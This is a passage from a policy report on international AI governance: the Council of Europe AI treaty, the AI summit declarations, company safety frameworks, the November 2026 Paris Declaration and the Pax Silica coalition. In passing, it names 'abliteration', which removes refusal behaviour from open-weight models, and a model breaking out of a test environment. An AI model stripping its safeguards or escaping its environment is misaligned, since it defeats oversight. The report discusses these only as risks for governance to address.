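Each party must have at least one independent body to oversee compliance at home, with enough powers, staff and money to do the job. This can be an existing body, such as a data protection authority.

Representatives of the governments that have joined the treaty follow up on it internationally through the *Conference of the Parties*. Each party must send the Conference a report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, suggest amendments and recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations are not binding. It has no fixed meeting schedule. If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, they must negotiate or find another peaceful solution.

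The treaty therefore scores high on obligation but low on precision and delegation, the three scales used by Abbott and colleagues. In the strict-or-lax game, the reports may raise the chance *d* that other governments notice a breach, but the treaty sets no penalty *F*. A party can also leave with three to four months' notice.

### The HUDERIA method

Article 16 does not say how to carry out a risk assessment, but the Council of Europe offers a method called HUDERIA for assessing an AI system's risks and impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal, and the treaty's negotiating committee adopted the method on 28 November 2024, according to the Council of Europe's text of the method.

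An organisation starts with a *context-based risk analysis* (COBRA), collecting information about what the system is for, how it works and where people will use it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page explains that this helps users spot possible risks and decide what safeguards they need. The organisation also consults people the system may affect. It then estimates how serious, widespread, reversible and likely each harm would be, and draws up a plan to reduce it.

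For example, if a recruitment system turns out to be biased against some groups, the plan may include changing the algorithm or having people check its results, as Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* describes. The organisation must repeat the assessment as the technology or its setting changes.

Practical support has come more slowly than the method. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council of Europe launched a training academy and an online platform in June 2025. Ministers approved the detailed COBRA materials in February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) notice.

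HUDERIA is not mandatory, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as a guide to interpreting the treaty. Two parties can use different methods and reach different conclusions about the same system. A shared method would make their reports to the Conference easier to compare, but they would still have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

### A city that screens benefit claims

Suppose the treaty is in force and a city in a country bound by it hires a company to run an AI system that looks for fraud in benefit claims. The city receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 200 are fraudulent. The system flags 160 of the fraudulent claims and 490 (5%) of the 9,800 honest ones. About three quarters of the claims it flags are therefore honest.

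The treaty covers this system because "public authority" includes municipal bodies, and the company is acting for the city. The explanatory report names the distribution of welfare benefits as a use that governments should consider. The treaty's duties fall on the state, not directly on the city, so the national government must have rules or other measures under which the city identifies the risks, records them and monitors the results. A trial on old claims would probably have revealed the false alarms, though the government could decide that such a trial was not "appropriate".

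Now suppose the city stops an honest claimant's payments after the system flags her. Under Articles 14 and 15, the state must make sure she can get enough information to contest the decision, can complain to a competent authority, and has effective procedural safeguards. The explanatory report suggests that a person should review such decisions before or after they take effect.

However, these duties apply only if the system significantly affects human rights, and the duty to give her enough information applies only if the system also made or "substantially informed" the decision. Each state decides what both conditions mean. The city could argue that a caseworker made the decision and treated the flag as one factor among many. Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the first condition because human rights law normally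 requires a remedy for minor interferences too.

The claimant would take her complaint to a national body, such as an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. In some countries a charity could complain as well. If the national body did nothing, neither she nor the charity could take the case to the Conference of the Parties, which does not hear individual complaints. Another government could raise the matter there, but the Conference could only make a recommendation or help the two governments settle it.

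Existing human rights law gives her a stronger route if her country belongs to the Council of Europe. Once she has exhausted her remedies in the national courts, she can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding. She would have to show a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, not of the AI treaty. But the Court often uses other treaties to interpret the Convention, so Stoyanova expects the AI treaty's principles to help shape human rights law. A claimant in Canada or Japan could not apply to the Court, because neither country is a member of the Council of Europe.

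In 2020, when there was no treaty on AI, a court in The Hague relied on the older law to rule that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. The new treaty may add more protection in countries with weaker courts or no clear rules on automated decisions.

The treaty may also add less in federal countries. A federal state can reserve the right to apply the treaty in line with its own division of powers. Its central government must still comply, but on subjects that states or provinces control, it may only have to inform them of the treaty and encourage them to act. If welfare were one of those subjects, the city in the example might not have to comply.

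### The dispute over private companies

The choice about private companies was not in the first draft. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the negotiators removed several firm duties. The table compares the first draft, from June 2022, with the final treaty.

| Subject | First draft, June 2022 | Final treaty, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same scope as public bodies | Each party chooses how to address the risks |
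| People affected | Rights to human review and to know they are dealing with AI | General duties on states, with no specific right to human review |
| Use by public bodies | Needed a legal basis and a check that it was necessary and proportionate | Must be consistent with human rights |
| Risk levels | "Significant" and "unacceptable" levels, with possible bans | No levels; each party considers whether a ban is needed |
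| National oversight | Supervisory authorities whose procedures could lead to bans | Independent oversight, with no specific power to ban |

By early 2023, the draft treaty no longer included the risk levels or the supervisors' role in bans. The July 2023 draft also dropped direct coverage of companies and most of the individual rights.

According to press reports during the talks, the US led a push for the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to include companies. The European Commission resisted because the EU was about to regulate companies under its own AI Act. Civil society groups wanted the same duties for public and private bodies and opposed a broad exemption for national security. They also complained that the negotiators had moved the drafting into closed meetings, reportedly at the request of the US.

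In 2024 Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir reported on the finished draft for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, and the responsible committee proposed changes in response to criticism of the draft. Ministers nevertheless kept the provision that lets each country choose how to cover private companies.

The positions of Canada, Japan and the other observer states are harder to establish. When Stoyanova asked for the negotiating records in 2025, the secretariat replied that states' positions were not publicly accessible.

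### Did wider membership weaken the treaty?

Critics say the Council of Europe gave up strong obligations to get the United States and other non-member states to join. The best evidence is the clause on private companies, which lets a country without a general AI law join without passing one and matches what the United States reportedly wanted.

The evidence is weaker for the rest of the treaty. The feasibility study of December 2020 had already made the case for a framework convention with broad principles and wide discretion for states. It gave three reasons: detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and more states would be willing to join a framework convention. The third reason supports the critics' argument, but the other two would have applied to a purely European treaty as well.

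The first draft is also an imperfect baseline, because the committee's chair and secretariat wrote the early drafts and no group of governments had agreed to them. European governments may have objected to some of the same duties, and they had their own reasons to protect their intelligence services. Without the negotiating records, outsiders can't tell which government asked for each deletion.

Stoyanova also cautions that vaguer duties are not always weaker. A provider can argue that its system falls outside the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act, for instance because the system performs only a "narrow procedural task", but the treaty has no such category.

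Wider membership therefore probably weakened the duties on private companies, but it does not fully explain the treaty's general vagueness. The compromise has also brought limited outside participation so far, as six of the eleven outside states have not signed and none has ratified. The EU and Norway can still apply the full principles to companies, so the compromise does least harm where governments already wanted strict rules. But a government that prefers lax rules can join and keep them, so the compromise leaves the temptation in the strict-or-lax game almost unchanged.

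### Frontier models

The treaty does not mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities or the loss of human control over AI. It sets no test that a developer must pass before releasing a powerful model.

Article 3 also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains a model to find software weaknesses and tests it on isolated computers would probably be outside the treaty. If it tested the model on a working hospital network, the exemption would no longer apply. According to the explanatory report, once a system is released, its design and development should in principle comply as well. That may be too late to prevent harm from a model that is dangerous as soon as people can download it.

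Even after a private developer releases an AI system, the developer's duties would depend on the choices of the countries where it operates. Under the EU's declaration, it would have to follow the AI Act, while another party to the treaty might rely on voluntary commitments.

On a broader reading, Article 16 could require governments to assess the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because this would threaten the right to life. Article 25 also directs parties to exchange information about serious risks, including those that arise in research. These articles give governments some basis for using the treaty for frontier safety, but a reluctant government could comply without setting any limit on frontier models.

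The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and one could cover frontier models. This would be the first of Abbott and Snidal's routes to harder law, in which a framework treaty gains detail. A separate protocol would be easier to agree than an amendment, which takes effect only once every party has accepted it. But the protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries with the leading developers might stay out.

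### The precedent of the Budapest Convention

An earlier Council of Europe treaty, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, spread well beyond Europe. It opened for signature on 23 November 2001, also required five ratifications, and took effect on 1 July 2004. It now has 84 parties. At least 38 of them, including Canada, Japan and the United States, are from outside the 46-member Council.

To match that pace, the AI treaty would have to take effect by April 2027, which would require four more ratifications by the end of 2026. But a slow start does not mean the treaty will fail. The United States took almost five years to ratify the Budapest Convention, and Japan and Canada took more than ten.

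The more important difference is what members gain. The Budapest Convention requires parties to outlaw certain computer crimes and helps their police work together. If a fraudster in one country uses a server in another, investigators can ask the second country to preserve the data before someone deletes it. Each new party is another country the existing ones can ask for help, which gives countries a practical reason to join and to encourage others to join.

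Parties to the AI treaty exchange information and get a seat at the Conference of the Parties, but they get nothing as immediately useful as evidence for a criminal trial. A government can also copy the treaty's principles into national law without joining. Joining may still be worthwhile as a public commitment that later governments would find awkward to abandon, or as a way to influence future protocols.

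States that did not take part in the negotiations, such as Brazil, India and South Korea, can't join yet. The Council of Europe can invite them only after the treaty has entered into force, and every existing party must agree. The next few ratifications are especially important because they would open the treaty to most of the world's countries.

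## Leaders' summits and signed declarations

The Council of Europe's treaty gained only one ratification in its first two years. Leaders can agree on a declaration much faster because it creates no legal duties and needs no vote in parliament. Governments issued declarations at four AI summits between 2023 and 2026, held in Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and at a separate meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026. The United States joined all of these declarations except the two from Paris.

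### How governments write and sign a declaration

The host government usually writes a first draft and sends it to officials in the countries it has invited. The officials ask for changes, and the host decides which ones will keep the support of enough governments. Every member has to accept the leaders' text at a G7 summit, but each government at an AI summit can decide whether to endorse the final text, so the host publishes a list of those that did.

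Courts do not apply declarations, so the list of signatories is the main evidence of which governments accepted one. An opposition politician can quote the text against a government that signed, and other governments can see from a missing name where to expect resistance.

The wish for many signatories also affects a declaration's wording. Suppose one government will sign only if the text mentions an international testing body, and another only if it doesn't. The host can lose one signatory, drop the subject, or write that countries "value cooperation on testing", which both can accept because it requires nothing of either.

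Lists of signatories can be inconsistent. For the Paris summit of February 2025, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries, while the law firm Pinsent Masons counted 60 states and territories. John Kirton, who leads a research group on the G7 at the University of Toronto, later put the number at 62, plus the EU and the African Union (Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*). Some governments probably joined after the ceremony, but there were also clerical errors. One online copy of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which appears in another copy of the Paris Summit (2025) text.

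### The four summits

| Summit | Host | Who signed | Central promise | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Identify the risks of frontier AI together | A scientific report on AI safety; more summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration; China did not | Pursue safety, innovation and inclusion together | The testing network; safety frameworks from companies |
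| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | About 60 countries, including China, and the EU; not the United States or the United Kingdom | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | An observatory on AI's energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | The United States joined, after staying out in Paris | Spread the use and benefits of AI | Developers' promises on usage data and languages; hosts chosen up to 2028 |

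China and the United States both signed at Bletchley. Since then, each has stayed out of at least one text that the other accepted.

### From safety to adoption

The summits' names are a first indication of how the agenda changed. Britain hosted an AI *Safety* Summit, France an AI *Action* Summit and India an AI *Impact* Summit.

The declarations also shifted in emphasis from safety towards innovation. At Bletchley, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and most of their promises were about understanding and reducing that danger. In Paris, safety was one of seven qualities they wanted AI to have: "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". According to extracts on the website AI for Less Suffering, the Paris statement rested on three principles: science, solutions (with an emphasis on open AI models) and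 policy standards. Its signatories praised Bletchley and promised to keep working on risks to information integrity, but Pinsent Masons listed innovation and the deployment of AI first in its summary of the priorities.

The organisers of the New Delhi summit divided its work into seven themes, called chakras, one of which was safe and trusted AI. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), the French safety organisation CeSIA argues that voluntary principles are bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. It wants a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to set common red lines and check whether countries respect them.

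The G7's texts changed even more sharply. Kirton counts 24 promises on AI from the leaders' 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, of which 21 (88%) dealt with risks. The leaders' 2025 statement on AI, from their summit in Kananaskis, also in Canada, contained 47 promises, of which only eight (17%) mentioned any risk. Donald Trump was the American president at both summits, so a change of president can't explain the difference.

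Counting promises gives a fair idea of what leaders wanted to talk about, but it is a crude method, since one firm limit on dangerous models would matter more than twenty sentences about training courses. As the AI summits grew, they included more countries that develop no frontier models. The governments of these countries have more to gain from a text about access to computing power than from one about controlling such models, which probably explains part of the shift.

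### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed their own pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable.

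The companies accepted outside evaluation in principle. They also agreed that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or release a model if they could not bring its risk below the threshold, according to *Appel de Paris* (2026), a French blog post by Technomedia. But each company sets its own threshold. A company could decide that a model is intolerable only if it could help an untrained person build a biological weapon from start to finish. It could then release a model that helps with most of the steps and still keep its promise.

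By 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had theirs before the Seoul summit began, so the promise made there did not prompt those frameworks. But Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published in the weeks before the Paris deadline, which suggests that the promise had some effect on them.

Most of the frameworks were thin. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored only 52%. Companies generally failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The second omission undermines the central promise made in Seoul, because nobody can check whether a company has stopped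 in time if it never specified when it would stop.

SaferAI graded the companies' written frameworks, so its scores don't measure how the companies act. A company may test its models carefully despite having a poor framework, or ignore a good one under commercial pressure. The scores also depend on SaferAI's view of good practice, which goes beyond what the companies promised in Seoul.

### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

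The US and Britain had not signed the Paris AI summit's declaration by its last day, 11 February 2025. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* reported that the US gave no immediate explanation and that a British spokesperson said discussions were continuing.

The British government later told *The Guardian* that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Britain agreed with much of the rest and signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris the same day.

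Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the main source for the American position. He warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation and risk-taking, the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported. Pinsent Masons considered the precise reasons for the position unclear but noted that parts of the statement conflicted with the new administration's policies.

If Britain and the US stated their real reasons, their objections were nearly opposite. Britain wanted more on governance and security, while the US wanted less regulation. France could hardly have satisfied both with one set of changes. Britain may also have been reluctant to break with the US so early in a new presidency, though its published reasons don't include this.

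A year later, the US endorsed the New Delhi declaration without changing its position on global rules. It could sign because the declaration was about spreading AI's benefits and included no commitments the US objected to.

### Proposals to repair the summit series

Velasco and colleagues, a group of fourteen that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the series for the Oxford Martin School in July 2026, updating a memo from January 2025. They welcome the wider participation in Paris and New Delhi but want the series to mature as an institution. They make four proposals:

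- a two-track model of participation
- a more durable secretariat
- an agenda that successive hosts coordinate
- separate technical meetings to support the summits

All four reflect a concern that a larger public event may crowd out sustained work on frontier models. Each host has about a year to prepare, wants to show its own results, and has little reason to spend the summit checking whether companies kept promises made to a previous host. A permanent secretariat could at least keep a list of those promises and report on them at each summit. No one was responsible for doing this when the deadline set in Seoul came due at the Paris summit.

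Better organisation would not remove the disagreement between governments, however. A secretariat could not have persuaded the US to sign in February 2025. Governments would also face a difficult decision about whom to include in a smaller track for frontier AI, particularly whether to include China.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November, nine months after the New Delhi summit, President Emmanuel Macron returned to the subject of AI safety at a meeting outside the summit series. About 50 leaders, company heads and researchers attended, either at the Élysée Palace or by video. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that leaders at the earlier G7 summit in Évian had agreed to data sharing and to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing models.

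Macron's office published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). This report uses the second name.

The lists of signatories also differ. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) contains Canada's list.

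| List | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 9 November | Six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Ten: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Domyn |
| Netherlands, 10 November | Nine: the same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | Nine: the same companies without Sakana AI |
| Élysée, as Technomedia described it on 10 November | Twelve, including Canada, France and Kenya, but not Japan or the United Kingdom | Ten |

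The declaration is open to new signatures, so the number of states unsurprisingly grew. But that doesn't explain why Japan and the United Kingdom were on the Dutch list and not on the French one on the same day. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the discussion but does not mention a signature. It is therefore certain that six states signed, but unclear whether the United Kingdom and Japan did.

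The United States did not sign. It is on neither the Canadian nor the Dutch list, and Technomedia found it missing from the French one. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless took part in the meeting. China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign either. All three companies had made the Seoul promises.

The Canadian list included four civil society groups: LawZero (led by Bengio), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri (a French foreign-policy institute). Technomedia counted seven a day later.

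### What the signatories promised

| Subject | Who promises | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers | Build a common framework for testing frontier models, and publish results in a standard format in a shared public repository | Only "non-sensitive" results |
| Safety standards | All signatories | Comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise | No effect where authorities have set none |
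| Outside testing | Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers | Be able to restrict, pause or stop a model, including during training and internal use | Only operations within their control |
| Incidents | Governments, researchers and developers | Share information and early warnings about serious incidents | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
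| Whistleblowers | Governments | Offer secure, confidential channels for reporting systemic risks | Concerns must have reasonable grounds |
| Liability | Governments | Recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | No rule on who that is |

The shutdown promise covers models before their release, which most earlier texts do not. The developers who signed in Paris accepted that they must be able to stop a model while they are still training it or using it internally, whereas the Council of Europe's treaty largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available. This coverage matters if a model can do damage before its release, for instance by breaking out of a test environment.

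The promise is much weaker for open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't switch off the copies. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", editing the parameters so the model no longer refuses requests. Developers only "acknowledge the risk" of this in the declaration, and they want to preserve the benefits of open models. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open models, probably could not have signed anything stricter.

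On evaluation, the signatories want to build on the testing network, whose members have so far withheld the scores of named models in their exercises on languages and agents. A public repository with results in one format would go further, and could let a small country's regulator compare two models without testing either. Its usefulness will depend on who decides which results are sensitive. If the developer decides, the worst results may never be published.

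The versions also differ slightly in wording. The French and Dutch texts call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian text omits verification. This could be an editing error or the result of a late negotiation. None of the versions makes anyone responsible for verifying that the signatories keep their promises.

Suppose a signatory is about to release a model, and an outside evaluator finds that it can break into hospital networks. Under the declaration, the developer should disclose the capability and warn governments, and a summary might go into the repository. If the developer wants to release the model anyway, national law determines whether anyone can stop it. The EU's AI Act gives regulators powers over general-purpose models, but the declaration gives no such powers to regulators in countries without a similar law.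 Technomedia ends with the same question of who could make a developer delay.

### Supporters, critics and follow-up

Macron presented the meeting as a success, with commitments on independent evaluation, incident alerts and developers' responsibility, and spoke of AI's "real risks to our collective security". The declaration has some advantages over the Seoul promises. Technomedia sees it as an attempt to make the companies' self-assessments comparable, and it politically binds governments as well as companies. SaferAI, a severe critic of the companies' frameworks, signed it, which suggests that it thought the declaration worth supporting.

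CeSIA, by contrast, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Technomedia adds that it has no timetable or penalties and leaves open how outside experts would get access to models. In the strict-or-lax game, early warnings and published results could raise the chance *d* that others notice a breach, but the penalty *F* is still only embarrassment.

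Several of the promises also repeat existing legal requirements for developers that operate in the EU. Technomedia notes that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to run standardised tests and report serious incidents. The declaration would make more difference if it led governments outside the EU to ask for the same, but its signatories have set no date for a framework, a repository or another meeting.

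The list of states may be short because governments stayed away from a text more demanding than the one some 60 countries had signed in Paris the year before. Alternatively, France may have invited fewer governments because this was a one-day meeting and not a summit. The United States was invited but absent.

Declarations are also beginning to cite one another. The signatories refer to the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul promises and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The last seems to be an appeal of 21 September 2026, in which leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of advanced AI. France was not among those countries when the appeal was published, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

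### Do leaders keep their promises?

The best-known evidence comes from the G7. Kirton's research group checks whether members keep selected summit promises, and he reports average compliance of 92% on AI, compared with 78% for all subjects since the summits began. He concludes that what leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home".

The group scores each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, and converts the average score *S* into a percentage with the formula 50(*S* + 1). A promise that every member kept only in part would score 50%. The Charlevoix promise that the group assessed scored 75%, or *S* = 0.5. Eight members (the seven countries and the EU) would get that score if four complied fully and four partly.

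The 92% is the average score of only four promises, one each from 2018 (75%), 2019 (100%), 2021 (94%) and 2023 (100%). G7 leaders made 57 promises on AI between 2018 and 2024, so the group had assessed 7% of them. With so few scores, a fifth promise scoring 21% would bring the average down to 78%, the same as for every other subject.

The promises were also fairly easy to keep. In 2018 members said they would promote retraining for workers whose jobs were changing. In 2019 they were to "continue to explore ways" to share research, and in 2021 they would "aim to rally all partners" around their approach to AI before a GPAI summit. Governments might well have done all of this without a leaders' summit, and none of it required them to restrict a developer.

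Kirton's figures thus show compliance, but not that the promises changed what governments did. Kirton also clearly admires the G7 and wrote the paper for a lunch that Amazon Web Services helped to organise. The Seoul frameworks are better evidence of an effect, because several companies did something new shortly before a fixed deadline. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 sets no deadline, and most of its commitments are too vague to score.

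### Who hosts in 2027

Burnham announced at the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). The agreement Britain wants, the Manchester Compact, would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

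These aims overlap heavily with the Paris Declaration's, but the G20 includes both the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needs both countries' support. The White House still opposed global governance of AI in October, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, also lists as obstacles China's own ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable.

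The British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight now (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). If the G20 talks drag on, Britain could end the year without an international agreement or an AI law.

The United States, whose government is the most sceptical of shared rules, will hold the G7 presidency in 2027 and control the group's agenda. Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit, in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host the one after it, in 2028.

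## Who is admitted: democracies, supply-chain partners or every state

Some founders of AI forums look for partners that share democratic values, and others for partners that are useful to a supply chain. The UN opens its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to every member state. The United Arab Emirates, which is due to host the 2028 AI summit, has hereditary rulers and would fail a strict test of democracy. But it belongs to Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain coalition, and can attend the UN dialogue.

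| Rule | Example | Members | What members gain | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared democratic values | G7 | Seven countries and the EU | Faster agreement, including on rights | China and most of the world |
| Usefulness to a supply chain | Pax Silica | 24 signatories after June 2026 | Investment and a promise of access to technology | China, Canada, Mexico |
| Every state | UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | A hearing | No UN member |
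| Open to all, by China's account | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Help with building AI at home | All Western countries |

### Shared democratic values

The main argument for admitting only democracies is that governments that answer to voters and courts can trust one another with more sensitive information and technology. For example, if Canada's AI institute discovered how to make a model write working cyberattacks, it could warn its British counterpart with little fear that the British police would use the method against journalists. At the Évian summit in June 2026, President Macron said that democratic countries ultimately want to keep advanced AI systems from authoritarian regimes, according to Newsday (2026).

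Few forums apply the rule strictly. GPAI has admitted Saudi Arabia. France invited the leaders of Qatar and the UAE to the G7 summit in Évian (G7 Information Centre, 2026).

Officials also use the word "values" loosely. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen went to Brazil that month to sign a digital partnership and said the country shared very much the same values as the EU. She mentioned open markets, secure technologies and a rules-based order. Brazil is a democracy, but an undemocratic government could also offer all three.

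"Like-minded" is an even looser term. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses it for the members of Pax Silica, which include Qatar and the UAE. These governments may well agree about chips, but that is a poor guide to their views on surveillance.

### Usefulness to a supply chain

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, as recorded in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The official text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attached to its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chips, data centres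 and frontier models. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and overcapacity, and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", but they don't mention democracy or human rights.

The declaration is not binding. It uses mild verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor", so no government could accuse another of breaking a clear promise.

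Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the UAE had joined Pax Silica before its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Ten more joined there: the EU and three of its member states (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 by August. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

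Panama qualifies because its position on a trade route is useful, and its political system has little to do with it. The US State Department wants to test a "Silicon Highway" in Panama's ports, a system that would check cargo records cryptographically and use AI to assess the risk of each shipment. A crate of AI chips with consistent papers could clear customs faster, and inspectors could concentrate on crates whose papers don't match.

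The funding is less certain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had provided or the department had spent. The call for bids on the cargo system allowed up to $50 million per award, but the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0.

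Usefulness doesn't fully explain the membership. Canada has large mineral deposits and its own developer of advanced models, but it is not a member. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the coalition but reports that critics call it unfocused, centred on the United States, and inconsistent because it omits Canada and Mexico. Relations with Washington probably matter too, along with minerals and ports.

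### What the signatories have agreed to

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other governments signed a separate text on AI policy. Signing did not make a government a member of the coalition, although Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) counts all 35 as members.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in the official text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and scale "secure and trusted" AI. The signatories plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will consider exporting their AI technology together. They list "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law" as their shared values. The statement includes no duty to test a model before release, report an incident or let outsiders examine a system. A government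 with strict safety rules could therefore sign it, but the text would give that government no basis for asking other countries to adopt strict rules.

On 15 November 2026, a smaller group of ten governments went further on security by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the UAE, according to the State Department release quoted in *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026). *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same ten. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed.

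The signatories define two kinds of asset that they intend to protect together. One is sensitive technology, including software, materials and know-how that a hostile actor could use for military, intelligence or economic advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications. They also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI across the economy
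- cooperation on supply chains
- secure industrial hubs
- security and resilience

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, so any practical effect depends on later decisions.

"Security" here mostly means keeping technology out of the wrong hands. If spies copied the parameters of a frontier model from a data centre in Singapore, the theft would clearly fall within the declaration's subject. If a paying customer used the same model to plan a biological attack, it would be much harder to find anything in the reported text that applies. The group on security and resilience could take up this second risk if its members chose to.

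### The American hold on two models

Anyone can use a published principle, whether or not they belong to the forum that wrote it. But the developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and can refuse access. That makes access a *club good*, the economists' term for a benefit that a group can share among its members and deny to others. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could withhold this access.

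Anthropic released its model Mythos in April to a limited group of companies and agencies. Mythos was good at hacking, so these organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, recalls foreign diplomats' frustration that only American organisations took part at first. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation.

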